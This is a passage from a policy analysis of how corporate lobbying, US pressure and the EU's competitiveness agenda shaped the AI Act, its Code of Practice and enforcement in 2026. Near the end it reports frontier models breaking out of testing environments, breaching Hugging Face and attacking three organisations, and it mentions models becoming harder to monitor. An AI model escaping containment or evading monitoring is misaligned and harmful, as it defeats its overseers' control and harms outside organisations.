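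Good access still doesn't prove influence. In June 2025 the Commission sought out the companies because it wanted their signatures, so officials may have done as much persuading as the lobbyists. If access was always good, it also doesn't explain changes over time very well. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) found that technology companies already had disproportionate and often top-level access in 2023, when the EU was negotiating the Act. American developers' access could help explain why the rules were always lighter than campaigners wanted, but not why the chairs took discrimination off the mandatory list between December 2024 and March 2025.

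### What the €151 million covers

The digital industry's declared spending on lobbying in Brussels rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. Stieffatre reported in *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated these totals from the EU's transparency register, in which lobbying organisations declare their own budgets.

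The latest total covers 733 companies and associations, according to TechCentral.ie's *American tech giants strengthen their influence in Brussels* (2025). It includes their lobbying on every digital law, from telecoms to consumer protection. Nobody knows how much of it was spent on the AI Act, let alone the Code.

Part of the increase came from new registrations. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023) counted 651 companies and associations, so the number grew by about 13% in two years. The average budget grew by about 19%, from €174,000 to €206,000. Stieffatre names OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral as recent arrivals in Brussels that added to the total.

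Some of the money also comes from companies outside the United States. The ten biggest spenders declared €49 million in total, and Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, lists Spain's Telefónica, South Korea's Samsung and the association DigitalEurope among them. The research group SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* puts the 2025 spending of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than €35 million, roughly a quarter of the industry's total.

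These figures are also imprecise. Companies declare their spending in bands, and the campaigners used the lowest value of almost every band, according to the German news report *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*. The true total could therefore be higher. But LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) found that at least 16 of 189 companies and associations with declared budgets of €1 million or more had implausibly high figures.

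The 2026 study's total of €73 million for the technology sector covers only the 23 largest spenders, so it does not show a fall from the earlier €151 million. American budgets were still rising. Amazon's was €9 million and Apple's €8 million, up from €7 million each in the 2025 study.

Lobbying spending had been increasing since 2021, well before Trump's return. It increased faster after 2023, when the AI Act, the DSA and the DMA were taking effect and the EU was beginning to talk about simplification. Any of these would have given companies a reason to hire more lobbyists.

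Larger budgets probably affected the Code mainly by paying for staff. The industry had the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists in 2025, up from 699 in 2023, according to The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report*. Deadlines for comments on the drafts were short, and many civil society groups had only one or two people following the whole process. A company with a larger team could comment on more provisions in more detail, even if the chairs treated every comment equally.

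Meeting counts also don't show how much companies lobbied on AI. Large technology companies had 146 meetings with senior Commission staff in the first half of 2025. Amazon took part in 43 of them and Apple in 29, according to AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025*. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* notes a growing focus on AI. But Amazon also runs a marketplace and a cloud business, and Apple was in a dispute with the Commission over the DMA, so many of their meetings probably concerned other laws.

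For the omnibus, the Commission invited companies to "reality checks", workshops about how its rules worked in practice. LobbyControl counted 114 companies and nine civil society organisations among the 138 attendees at five of them. This shows that business had much better access than civil society, but the figures do not separate American companies from European ones. The imbalance is also consistent with the Commission's competitiveness agenda, since a Commission that wanted to cut companies' costs would naturally ask them which rules cost them most.

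### The threat not to sign

Unlike a regulation, the Code is voluntary, so companies could refuse to sign it. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without the main developers. The representative thought officials therefore wanted to give those developers enough to get them to sign, though not everything.

Meta used this leverage most openly. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in February 2025 that the company would not sign the draft as it stood. Google also cast doubt on whether it would take part. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM joined both companies in calling for a Code that was "as simple as possible", but the joint call included no threat to refuse to sign.

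The leverage was limited, because a company that refused to sign the Code would still have to comply with the Act. At that time the Commission could also have made the Code generally valid throughout the EU without anyone's signature. Nemitz and Oueslati urged the Commission to remember this and suggested that it could even adopt a stricter version.

The AI Office wanted companies to sign the code. In May 2025 one of its officials told Kroet, in *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*, that it was important for companies to sign, but could not say whether they would. In the same interview, the official was clear about having seen no change in American companies' conduct under Trump. A later Euronews article left out a "not", which gave the impression that the companies were pulling back.

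If the official was right, American developers bargained in much the same way under Biden and Trump. Their lobbying would then be a separate cause, not just a way for the Trump administration to apply pressure. Meta may have been an exception. According to LobbyControl, Kaplan said in February 2025 that the company would turn to Trump whenever it felt EU regulation discriminated against it.

Most of the main developers eventually signed the Code of Practice. Stieffatre's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models* reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI were undecided the day after it was published. OpenAI soon said it would sign, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, Mistral and two German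 developers, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs, as signatories. Meta refused on 18 July, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports. In May, the AI Office official had said that signing only parts of the Code was not yet an option. xAI's choice suggests that the frontier safety chapter was not the main obstacle for every American company. But xAI signed the final version, which was much shorter than the earlier ones, and might have refused the December draft.

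The signatures don't show what the threat achieved, because Google might have signed a stricter Code and Meta might have rejected a weaker one. Benifei said after publication that model providers had obtained "important concessions", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. He was arguing that companies had no excuse for not following the Code, which gave him a reason to make it sound generous. But he was also taking credit for the improvements on fundamental rights and copyright, and admitting concessions made his own success look smaller.

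### The chief executives' letter

The best-known European lobbying effort was the open letter of 3 July 2025 to von der Leyen and three commissioners. The EU AI Champions Initiative organised the letter and published its text and signatures. News reports that day counted between 40 and 50 signatories, while the website now lists 58. They include the heads of Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz, BNP Paribas, TotalEnergies and Mistral, along with several associations of start-ups and AI companies.

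They asked for a two-year "clock-stop" before key duties under the AI Act began, including the rules for general-purpose models, due in August 2025, and the high-risk rules, due a year later. They wrote that companies needed time because standards and the Code were late, and that the EU needed time to simplify the rules. Their letter cited Draghi on competitiveness and did not mention the US government.

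In the letter, the European companies did not ask for any particular change to the Code, such as fewer tests or less outside evaluation. The letter is therefore little evidence that they caused the cuts to the safety chapter, though some may have asked for those cuts elsewhere. It is better evidence that they contributed to the omnibus, because they asked for the digital omnibus to include relief on AI more than four months before the Commission proposed it.

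The Commission gave the companies part of what they wanted. In July it refused a general grace period, though Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* described this as its position "at this stage". The omnibus later postponed only the high-risk rules.

### Siemens, SAP and Mistral

Siemens did not sign the letter, although Euronews listed it among the signatories. Siemens Energy, a separate company, did. According to Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP*, Siemens chief executive Roland Busch refused to sign because the proposal did not go far enough.

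In a July interview with the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, Busch and SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, said they wanted the EU to revise the AI Act and the laws that overlap with it. Business Today's *Siemens And SAP Chiefs Slam EU AI Laws For Hampering Innovation* (2025) reports that Busch called the AI Act a key reason for Europe falling behind and singled out the Data Act, which governs the use of corporate data. A focus on data makes sense for an industrial company, and a week later, in Bloomberg's *Siemens CEO Says Germany Has Big Industrial Data Set for AI Push* (2025), he argued that Germany should make more use of the data its factories and buildings produce. Rules on testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities were not his main concern.

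Mistral had more at stake in the Code because it trains general-purpose models itself. As Nemitz and Oueslati pointed out, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had said earlier in 2025 that Europe's main problem was fragmented markets and slow adoption of AI, not regulation. In July he signed the letter asking for a pause, and Mistral then signed the Code. Robin Rombach of Black Forest Labs had also signed the letter, and his company signed the Code too.

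A developer can, without contradiction, want the rules to start later and prefer the easiest way to comply once they start. Mistral behaved more like Google than like Meta, which makes it harder to treat European and American developers as opposing sides.

European companies also met senior politicians. The EU AI Champions Initiative planned to launch at the Paris summit in February 2025 and then hold a dialogue with von der Leyen and several heads of state and government. This is higher-level access than a workshop with the chairs, but probably less useful for changing a particular measure. The count of 146 meetings covers large technology companies and doesn't show how often Siemens, SAP or Mistral met the Commission. The EU register would also omit any lobbying they did through their own governments, which for Siemens and SAP would mostly have taken place in Berlin.

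### Demands on frontier models and on high-risk uses

The table compares some of the main requests with what happened.

| Who asked | Rules for general-purpose models | High-risk rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six American companies, spring 2025 | A simpler Code | No request | Shorter safety chapter |
| Google, June 2025 | Grace periods | No request | Lenient first year |
| European chief executives, July 2025 | Two-year pause | Two-year pause | Delay for the high-risk rules only |
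| Siemens and SAP, July 2025 | Not their main concern | Revision of the Act and overlapping laws | Delay, and separate treatment for machinery |
| European Digital SME Alliance | No request | Later start because standards were late | Delay of 12 to 16 months |
| Unsigned industry paper, spring 2026 | Pause until at least August 2028 | Pause until at least August 2028 | Delay for the high-risk rules only |

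The small-business request comes from the European Digital SME Alliance's *Help Europe Lead in AI*, an open letter with a countdown to the high-risk deadline. The paper in the last row, *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, is in the German parliament's lobby register. It objected to delaying only the high-risk rules and called for regulators to have an explicit duty to support innovation.

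American companies made most of the requests about what the Code should contain, while European companies mostly asked for more time and fewer overlapping rules. This supports the view that lobbying by American developers shaped the Code and lobbying by European companies shaped the omnibus. The division is not complete, because the European chief executives also wanted to postpone the rules for models.

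None of the requests in the table distinguished models with systemic risk from other general-purpose models. A pause would have covered both, so a company could have supported it to delay the copyright or documentation duties, without caring about frontier safety.

### How separate the two groups are

General Catalyst, an American venture capital company, leads the EU AI Champions Initiative and wrote the report on European AI that the initiative promotes. It therefore helped to organise the most prominent European request for a pause. But Airbus and TotalEnergies have their own lobbyists and their own reasons to dislike complicated rules, so General Catalyst probably did not need to persuade them to sign.

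An earlier campaign was more closely tied to an American developer. In September 2024, less than two weeks after Draghi's report, Meta coordinated an open letter called "EU needs AI", presented as representing European businesses. LobbyControl found that at least a third of its supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or had a close partnership with it. Up to two thirds may have had no such tie, so Meta could have been organising companies that already agreed with it.

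Associations such as DigitalEurope also include both American and European companies. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl note that DigitalEurope's members include all the large American technology companies, but its director-general told The Brussels Times that it had grown because European industries such as manufacturing and healthcare were using more digital technology.

American associations did not always agree with each other either, so treating "American companies" as one actor hides differences between them. CCIA Europe complained that companies signing the final Code would be at a disadvantage to those that refused. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, praised the Code's protection of trade secrets and its closer fit with the Act.

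Commercial partnerships give American and European companies some common interests. Mistral has American technology partners, and Siemens works with the American chip designer Nvidia. But a partnership does not give the American company control over its partner's lobbying. Siemens would want easier access to industrial data even if it bought its chips elsewhere.

American companies also used European complaints to support their own case. When Meta refused to sign the Code, it said it shared concerns European businesses had raised. This probably made its refusal look less like a dispute between an American company and the EU. European lobbying could therefore have helped American developers even if the two groups did not coordinate.

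European and American interests do conflict on some parts of the rules. Most of the chief executives' companies use AI models made by others, and the Act requires model providers to tell these customers what their models can and cannot do. The academics and campaigners who wrote to von der Leyen in June warned that weaker duties for developers would shift the compliance burden to start-ups and smaller companies. A European company that builds products on an American model could therefore be worse off under a weaker Code.

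It is a little surprising, then, that the chief executives also asked to pause the rules for general-purpose models. Mistral may have wanted this pause, or General Catalyst may have encouraged it. The simplest explanation is that the signatories wanted the whole Act delayed and did not examine which duties would have helped them. Earlier drafts of the letter, or emails about it, could show who added the request.

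## Comparison with cases where one of the pressures was absent or changed

A suspected cause was not necessary if the EU softened a rule when it was absent, and it was not enough on its own if the EU kept a rule when it was present. Four other cases allow such comparisons. The events of 2026 do too, because both American pressure and the perceived danger of AI changed during the year.

None of these cases cleanly isolates the effect of one pressure. Four of the five explanations name a pressure that can be present or absent, which gives 16 possible combinations, but there are only six cases, even counting the Code and the omnibus. The fifth, drafting compromise, can't be tested by comparison with a case that lacked it, because every EU negotiation involves some.

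| Case | US government pressure | US developer lobbying | European company lobbying | Competitiveness agenda | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act talks, late 2023 | Criticism without threats | Strong | Strong, through three governments | Just beginning | Binding duties stayed |
| Data-centre clause, 2024 | None known | Strong | Some, through DigitalEurope | Just beginning | Clause followed the companies' wording |
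| Sustainability laws, 2025 | Strong by August | None known | Strong | Strong | Delays and permanent cuts |
| Platform and competition laws, 2025–26 | Strongest | Strong | Weak | Weak | Laws stayed, some enforcement slowed |
| The Code, 2025 | One formal demand, wider trade threats | Strong | Some | Some | Shorter safety chapter |
| AI omnibus, 2025–26 | Mostly indirect | Strong | Strong | Strong | Delay for the high-risk rules |

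### The 2023 dispute over foundation models

In November 2023, in the last weeks of negotiations on the AI Act, the European Parliament wanted binding duties for foundation models, as general-purpose models were then usually called. Euractiv's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* (2023) reported that the three largest member states instead wanted codes of conduct with no sanctions at first. Their joint paper called this "mandatory self-regulation", according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains that developers would choose whether to sign up, and the rules would bind those that did.

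Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had pressed their governments for lighter rules. Three European governments asked for a weaker system than anything the EU adopted in 2025. Joe Biden was president at the time, and although his administration had criticised parts of the draft Act, it did not threaten tariffs over it. This is strong evidence that European demand for softer frontier rules did not depend on Trump.

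The three governments mostly failed. In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on binding duties backed by fines. They left the detail to codes of practice, the instrument the governments had preferred.

For the Code, the comparison doesn't show that European pressure failed in 2023 because it was alone and succeeded in 2025 because American pressure had joined it. The Parliament could refuse a deal in 2023 but had no vote on the Code's wording in 2025. The governments had also tried to remove binding duties altogether in 2023, and their failure is weak evidence of how hard it was to shorten a voluntary text that explains those duties.

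The conclusion is more plausible for the omnibus, since the Parliament had a vote both times. But the Parliament elected in June 2024 was more conservative than the one that negotiated the Act, and by then the technical standards were late. Either change could have made a delay possible without American pressure.

The 2023 case also removes only pressure from the US government, so it offers some evidence about that government's influence but very little about the influence of American companies. These companies were lobbying in Brussels throughout the negotiations and would have benefited from self-regulation as much as Mistral. In February 2024, about two months after the deal, Microsoft announced an investment in Mistral, and some lawmakers asked whose interests the French company had been defending.

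### Energy use in data centres

The best textual evidence of company influence on EU technology policy concerns the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023. The directive requires operators of data centres above 500 kilowatts to publish information such as their energy and water use, except for trade and business secrets. In 2024 the Commission wrote a delegated act to implement it. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*, joint research with Corporate Europe Observatory, found that Microsoft and DigitalEurope had sent the Commission identical amendments that would treat all information about an individual data centre as confidential, so the public would see only totals for groups of centres.

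The Commission put both amendments into the act almost word for word, as Recital 12 and Article 5.5. Microsoft had warned that campaigners could otherwise obtain the figures through requests for access to documents. The clause requires authorities to keep the figures confidential even when they receive such requests. The Commission largely kept the clause in a new draft of April 2026.

Matching wording is much stronger evidence of copying than a match between a request and a result. Many people might independently want data-centre figures to be secret, but they would be very unlikely to say so in the same sentences. Suppose, for illustration, that such a close match was 20% likely if officials took the clause from the companies' papers, and 0.1% likely if they wrote it themselves. The likelihood ratio would be 200, so someone who initially gave copying a 10% probability should raise it to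 about 96%.

The Commission probably wouldn't have added the clause without being asked, because the directive made publication the rule and secrecy the exception, and the clause reversed this for individual centres. The copying alone doesn't quite show that the companies changed the policy, since officials who had already decided on confidentiality might have borrowed convenient wording.

The evidence is also less clear about which companies were responsible. Both Microsoft and DigitalEurope, an association with many European members, proposed the text. AlgorithmWatch treats Microsoft as the author, which is plausible because Microsoft asked for even more secrecy than DigitalEurope did, but the identical papers alone can't show who wrote the text first.

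Trump was not in office in 2024, and Draghi's report had not yet appeared when the Commission adopted the act that March. Lobbying by American companies could therefore weaken an EU rule without a threat from Washington and without the competitiveness programme in its later form. The procedure probably helped the companies, as it may have with the Code, because the Commission writes a delegated act itself and the Parliament and the Council can only object to the whole text.

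Corporate Europe Observatory reported no such copying in the Code. This is only weak evidence against the idea that American developers dictated the text, because the chairs, who were mostly academics, rewrote each draft in their own words and could have accepted a company's argument without using its language.

AlgorithmWatch reports that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the German association Bitkom have cited the data-centre clause in lobbying for secrecy in German law, arguing that national rules should be consistent with European ones.

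### Corporate sustainability rules

The EU was also cutting back other laws when it softened the AI Act. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) counts about a dozen omnibus bills since February 2025, in fields including defence, energy, chemicals and agriculture. AI developers had little reason to lobby on most of these. If their lobbying were the main reason the EU softened the AI Act, we would expect it to have cut less elsewhere.

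The EU made deeper cuts to its sustainability rules. The first omnibus, proposed on 26 February 2025, covered one law that requires companies to report on their environmental and social impact and another that requires them to look for abuses in their supply chains. In April the EU postponed reporting by two years for companies that had not yet started, and the first supply-chain duties by one year. The final deal, in December 2025, also made permanent cuts. It limited the supply-chain law to companies with more than 5,000 employees, up from 1,000 originally.

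The AI omnibus, by contrast, postponed the high-risk rules but left most of them intact. The EU made deeper cuts than these in a field where AI developers had nothing to gain, which supports the competitiveness agenda and European company lobbying as explanations for the AI omnibus.

But the US government also put pressure on the EU in this case. It got promises on both laws in the August 2025 trade statement. In October, the American energy secretary and Qatar's energy minister asked European leaders to repeal the supply-chain law or remove the parts they considered most damaging. Washington asked for more on sustainability, and more openly, than it did on the high-risk rules for AI. Someone who thinks American pressure weakened the AI rules could argue that the EU cut sustainability law further because the pressure was stronger.

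The order of events weakens that argument. Von der Leyen announced the sustainability package in November 2024, before Trump took office. In February 2025, the Commission proposed dropping the supply-chain law's EU-wide civil liability rules, so when the EU promised Washington changes to those rules in August, it was offering something it was doing anyway.

The same caution applies to the AI rules. A secret document in which the Commission promised Washington to delay the high-risk rules would be much weaker evidence of American influence than it appeared if the Commission had already decided on the delay. The date of the document would therefore matter more than the promise.

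### Platform and competition law

The US pressed the EU most openly over the DSA and the DMA, the laws on platforms and competition that Trump, Lutnick and Rubio repeatedly attacked. If American threats were enough to change EU technology law, these two laws should have changed first.

The digital packages that the Commission proposed in November 2025 softened data protection and AI rules but did not reopen the DSA or the DMA. The Commission also continued to impose fines, including €500 million on Apple and €200 million on Meta under the DMA in April 2025. In December 2025, it fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million under the DSA, 11 days after Lutnick offered lower steel tariffs in exchange for lighter rules. It fined Google €890 million in July 2026. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has also designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under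 the DSA, which gives a leading American AI developer new duties.

Enforcement did weaken a little. The Commission paused one fine during Trump's tariff threats. The fines were also far below what the laws allow. The DMA permits up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, and Apple's fine was well under 1%. Low fines are weak evidence that the Commission was afraid, because they can have legal reasons, such as the novelty of the law. The paused fine is better evidence, and it suggests that American pressure works more easily on decisions the Commission takes alone and without a deadline than on legislation.

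The Code and its lenient first year were decisions of roughly that kind. The survival of the DSA and the DMA is therefore good evidence that threats alone could not have produced the AI omnibus, which needed a majority in the Parliament, but weaker evidence that the threats had no effect on the Code.

The platform laws and the AI Act's high-risk rules also differ in which companies they affect. Most of the companies that the DMA restricts are American, and many European companies want the Commission to enforce it because they depend on those companies' services. The high-risk rules apply to European banks, employers and manufacturers. The platform laws survived strong pressure from Washington that European industry did not join, while the EU postponed the high-risk rules when European industry pushed hard and Washington asked for little in particular. This comparison is more informative about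 the omnibus than any of the others.

The comparison with the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act has an obvious weakness, because both laws already applied in full, while the AI Act's high-risk rules had not started and were easier to postpone. The American attacks on the two platform laws may also have backfired and protected them.

### Enforcing the frontier rules in 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Trump had announced a trade investigation in July because of the Google fine. The most serious incidents so far involving frontier models also happened that summer. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and how an Anthropic model reached the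 internet during tests and attacked three organisations.

American pressure and the perceived danger of AI had therefore increased at the same time. The Commission would likely have used its new powers slowly if it mainly feared Washington, and at once if it was mainly worried about the models.

On 31 July, senior Commission officials responded to the incidents by saying that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). The AI Office used its enforcement powers within weeks of gaining them, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes supervision before August as "very cooperative".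 That fits the lenient first year the Commission had promised, and the requests suggest that the leniency ended on schedule.

Virkkunen told Euractiv in an interview for *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model's use after release. She would not name the companies. Outside evaluation, which companies had tried to make voluntary while the chairs were writing the Code, became one of the first subjects of enforcement.

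The AI Office also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. It chose those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. The hacking incidents have nothing to do with copyright, so they can't explain these requests. The requests look like ordinary enforcement of a law already in force, and they went ahead during a trade dispute.

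*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents themselves. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) includes a spokesperson's description of the questions. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

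By 6 December 2026 the Commission had only asked companies questions and had not used its stronger powers, such as ordering corrective measures or imposing fines. Stanciuc, citing a Bloomberg article, reports that it was preparing formal investigations that could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

### Limits that date from before 2025

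If these cases fail, the 2025 changes may not be the reason. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Lawyers told reporters in October that this might put the incidents outside the Commission's powers. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption has been in the Act since 2024, so neither the Code nor the omnibus created this problem.

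The AI Office is also small. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people work on safety, well short of the 100 that Acemoglu, Hinton and others requested for the office's safety unit in June 2025. Too few staff can weaken enforcement as much as softer rules can. American pressure could explain the shortage, but tight budgets and competition from AI companies' salaries are more obvious reasons.

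EU officials say that the law is strong enough because it forces companies to reduce risks or face heavy fines and even bans, according to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), an AFP report. But Axel Voss, who belongs to the same party as von der Leyen, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, as Uuk's October newsletter reports. Voss had also wanted to keep the AI Liability Directive, and other members of the Parliament have now proposed adding liability rules to the Act. The incidents seem to have revived interest in such rules, which the Commission had abandoned when the danger looked more remote.

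### Before and after the midterm elections

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. If fear of Trump had been holding the EU back, the EU should have become bolder afterwards.

There is some evidence that the EU pursued international AI rules more actively once the US election had weakened Trump. Uuk's November newsletter summarises a Financial Times report that the EU was renewing its push for a global AI agreement, hoping that a weaker Trump and voters' anger at technology companies would make one more likely. Von der Leyen saw an opportunity to discuss the subject with Congress, though she expected it to take time. The Brussels Times' *European Parliament calls for renewed US ties after election ‘rebuke to Trump’* (2026) quotes Brando Benifei, who chairs the Parliament's delegation for relations with the United States, calling the election result a "clear signal against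 Donald Trump's agenda". Echikson and Bologa also thought that the EU had gained potential partners on technology regulation, in *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?* (2026).

But the EU had taken most of these positions before the election. Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) was published on 16 September, seven weeks before it. By early October, Virkkunen had promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security, while acknowledging that Washington opposed it. The EU had also backed a proposal from Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety, although Trump had dismissed existential risk from AI as a "hoax". The formal requests to developers were already under way.

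The election can't have caused any of that. It may have made European officials more hopeful about a global agreement, and it could have encouraged the Commission to consider formal investigations. A simpler explanation for considering them is that the Commission had asked questions in October and was now reading the answers.

The EU therefore became firmer on frontier models while American pressure was still high. This counts against the view that fear of Washington was the main influence on how the Commission handled these rules, at least in 2026. It is weaker evidence about 2025, when frontier models had not yet broken into other organisations' systems. Officials could have been just as afraid of Trump in both years but had a better reason to take the risk in 2026.

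Calling for a global agreement is also easier than fining an American company. According to Uuk's summary, the New York Times reported in September that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly, because of the possible economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow. The article attributed the Act's slow implementation to fears about competitiveness.

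The EU was firm on only part of the Act. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the EU was starting to enforce the frontier rules while postponing the high-risk rules. Both sets of rules faced the same US administration that summer, so general hostility from Washington can't explain the difference. The missing standards, European companies' objections and the nature of the incidents could all help to explain it.

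The incidents and the Commission's new powers came within weeks of each other, so it is harder to tell which made the Commission act. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions both, describing the rules as covering risks that had "recently drawn public attention", including AI acting outside human control. The copyright requests suggest that the Commission would have started enforcing the rules in August even without the incidents. The incidents are the more likely reason that it singled out OpenAI and Anthropic and did not accept the documents they had volunteered as enough.
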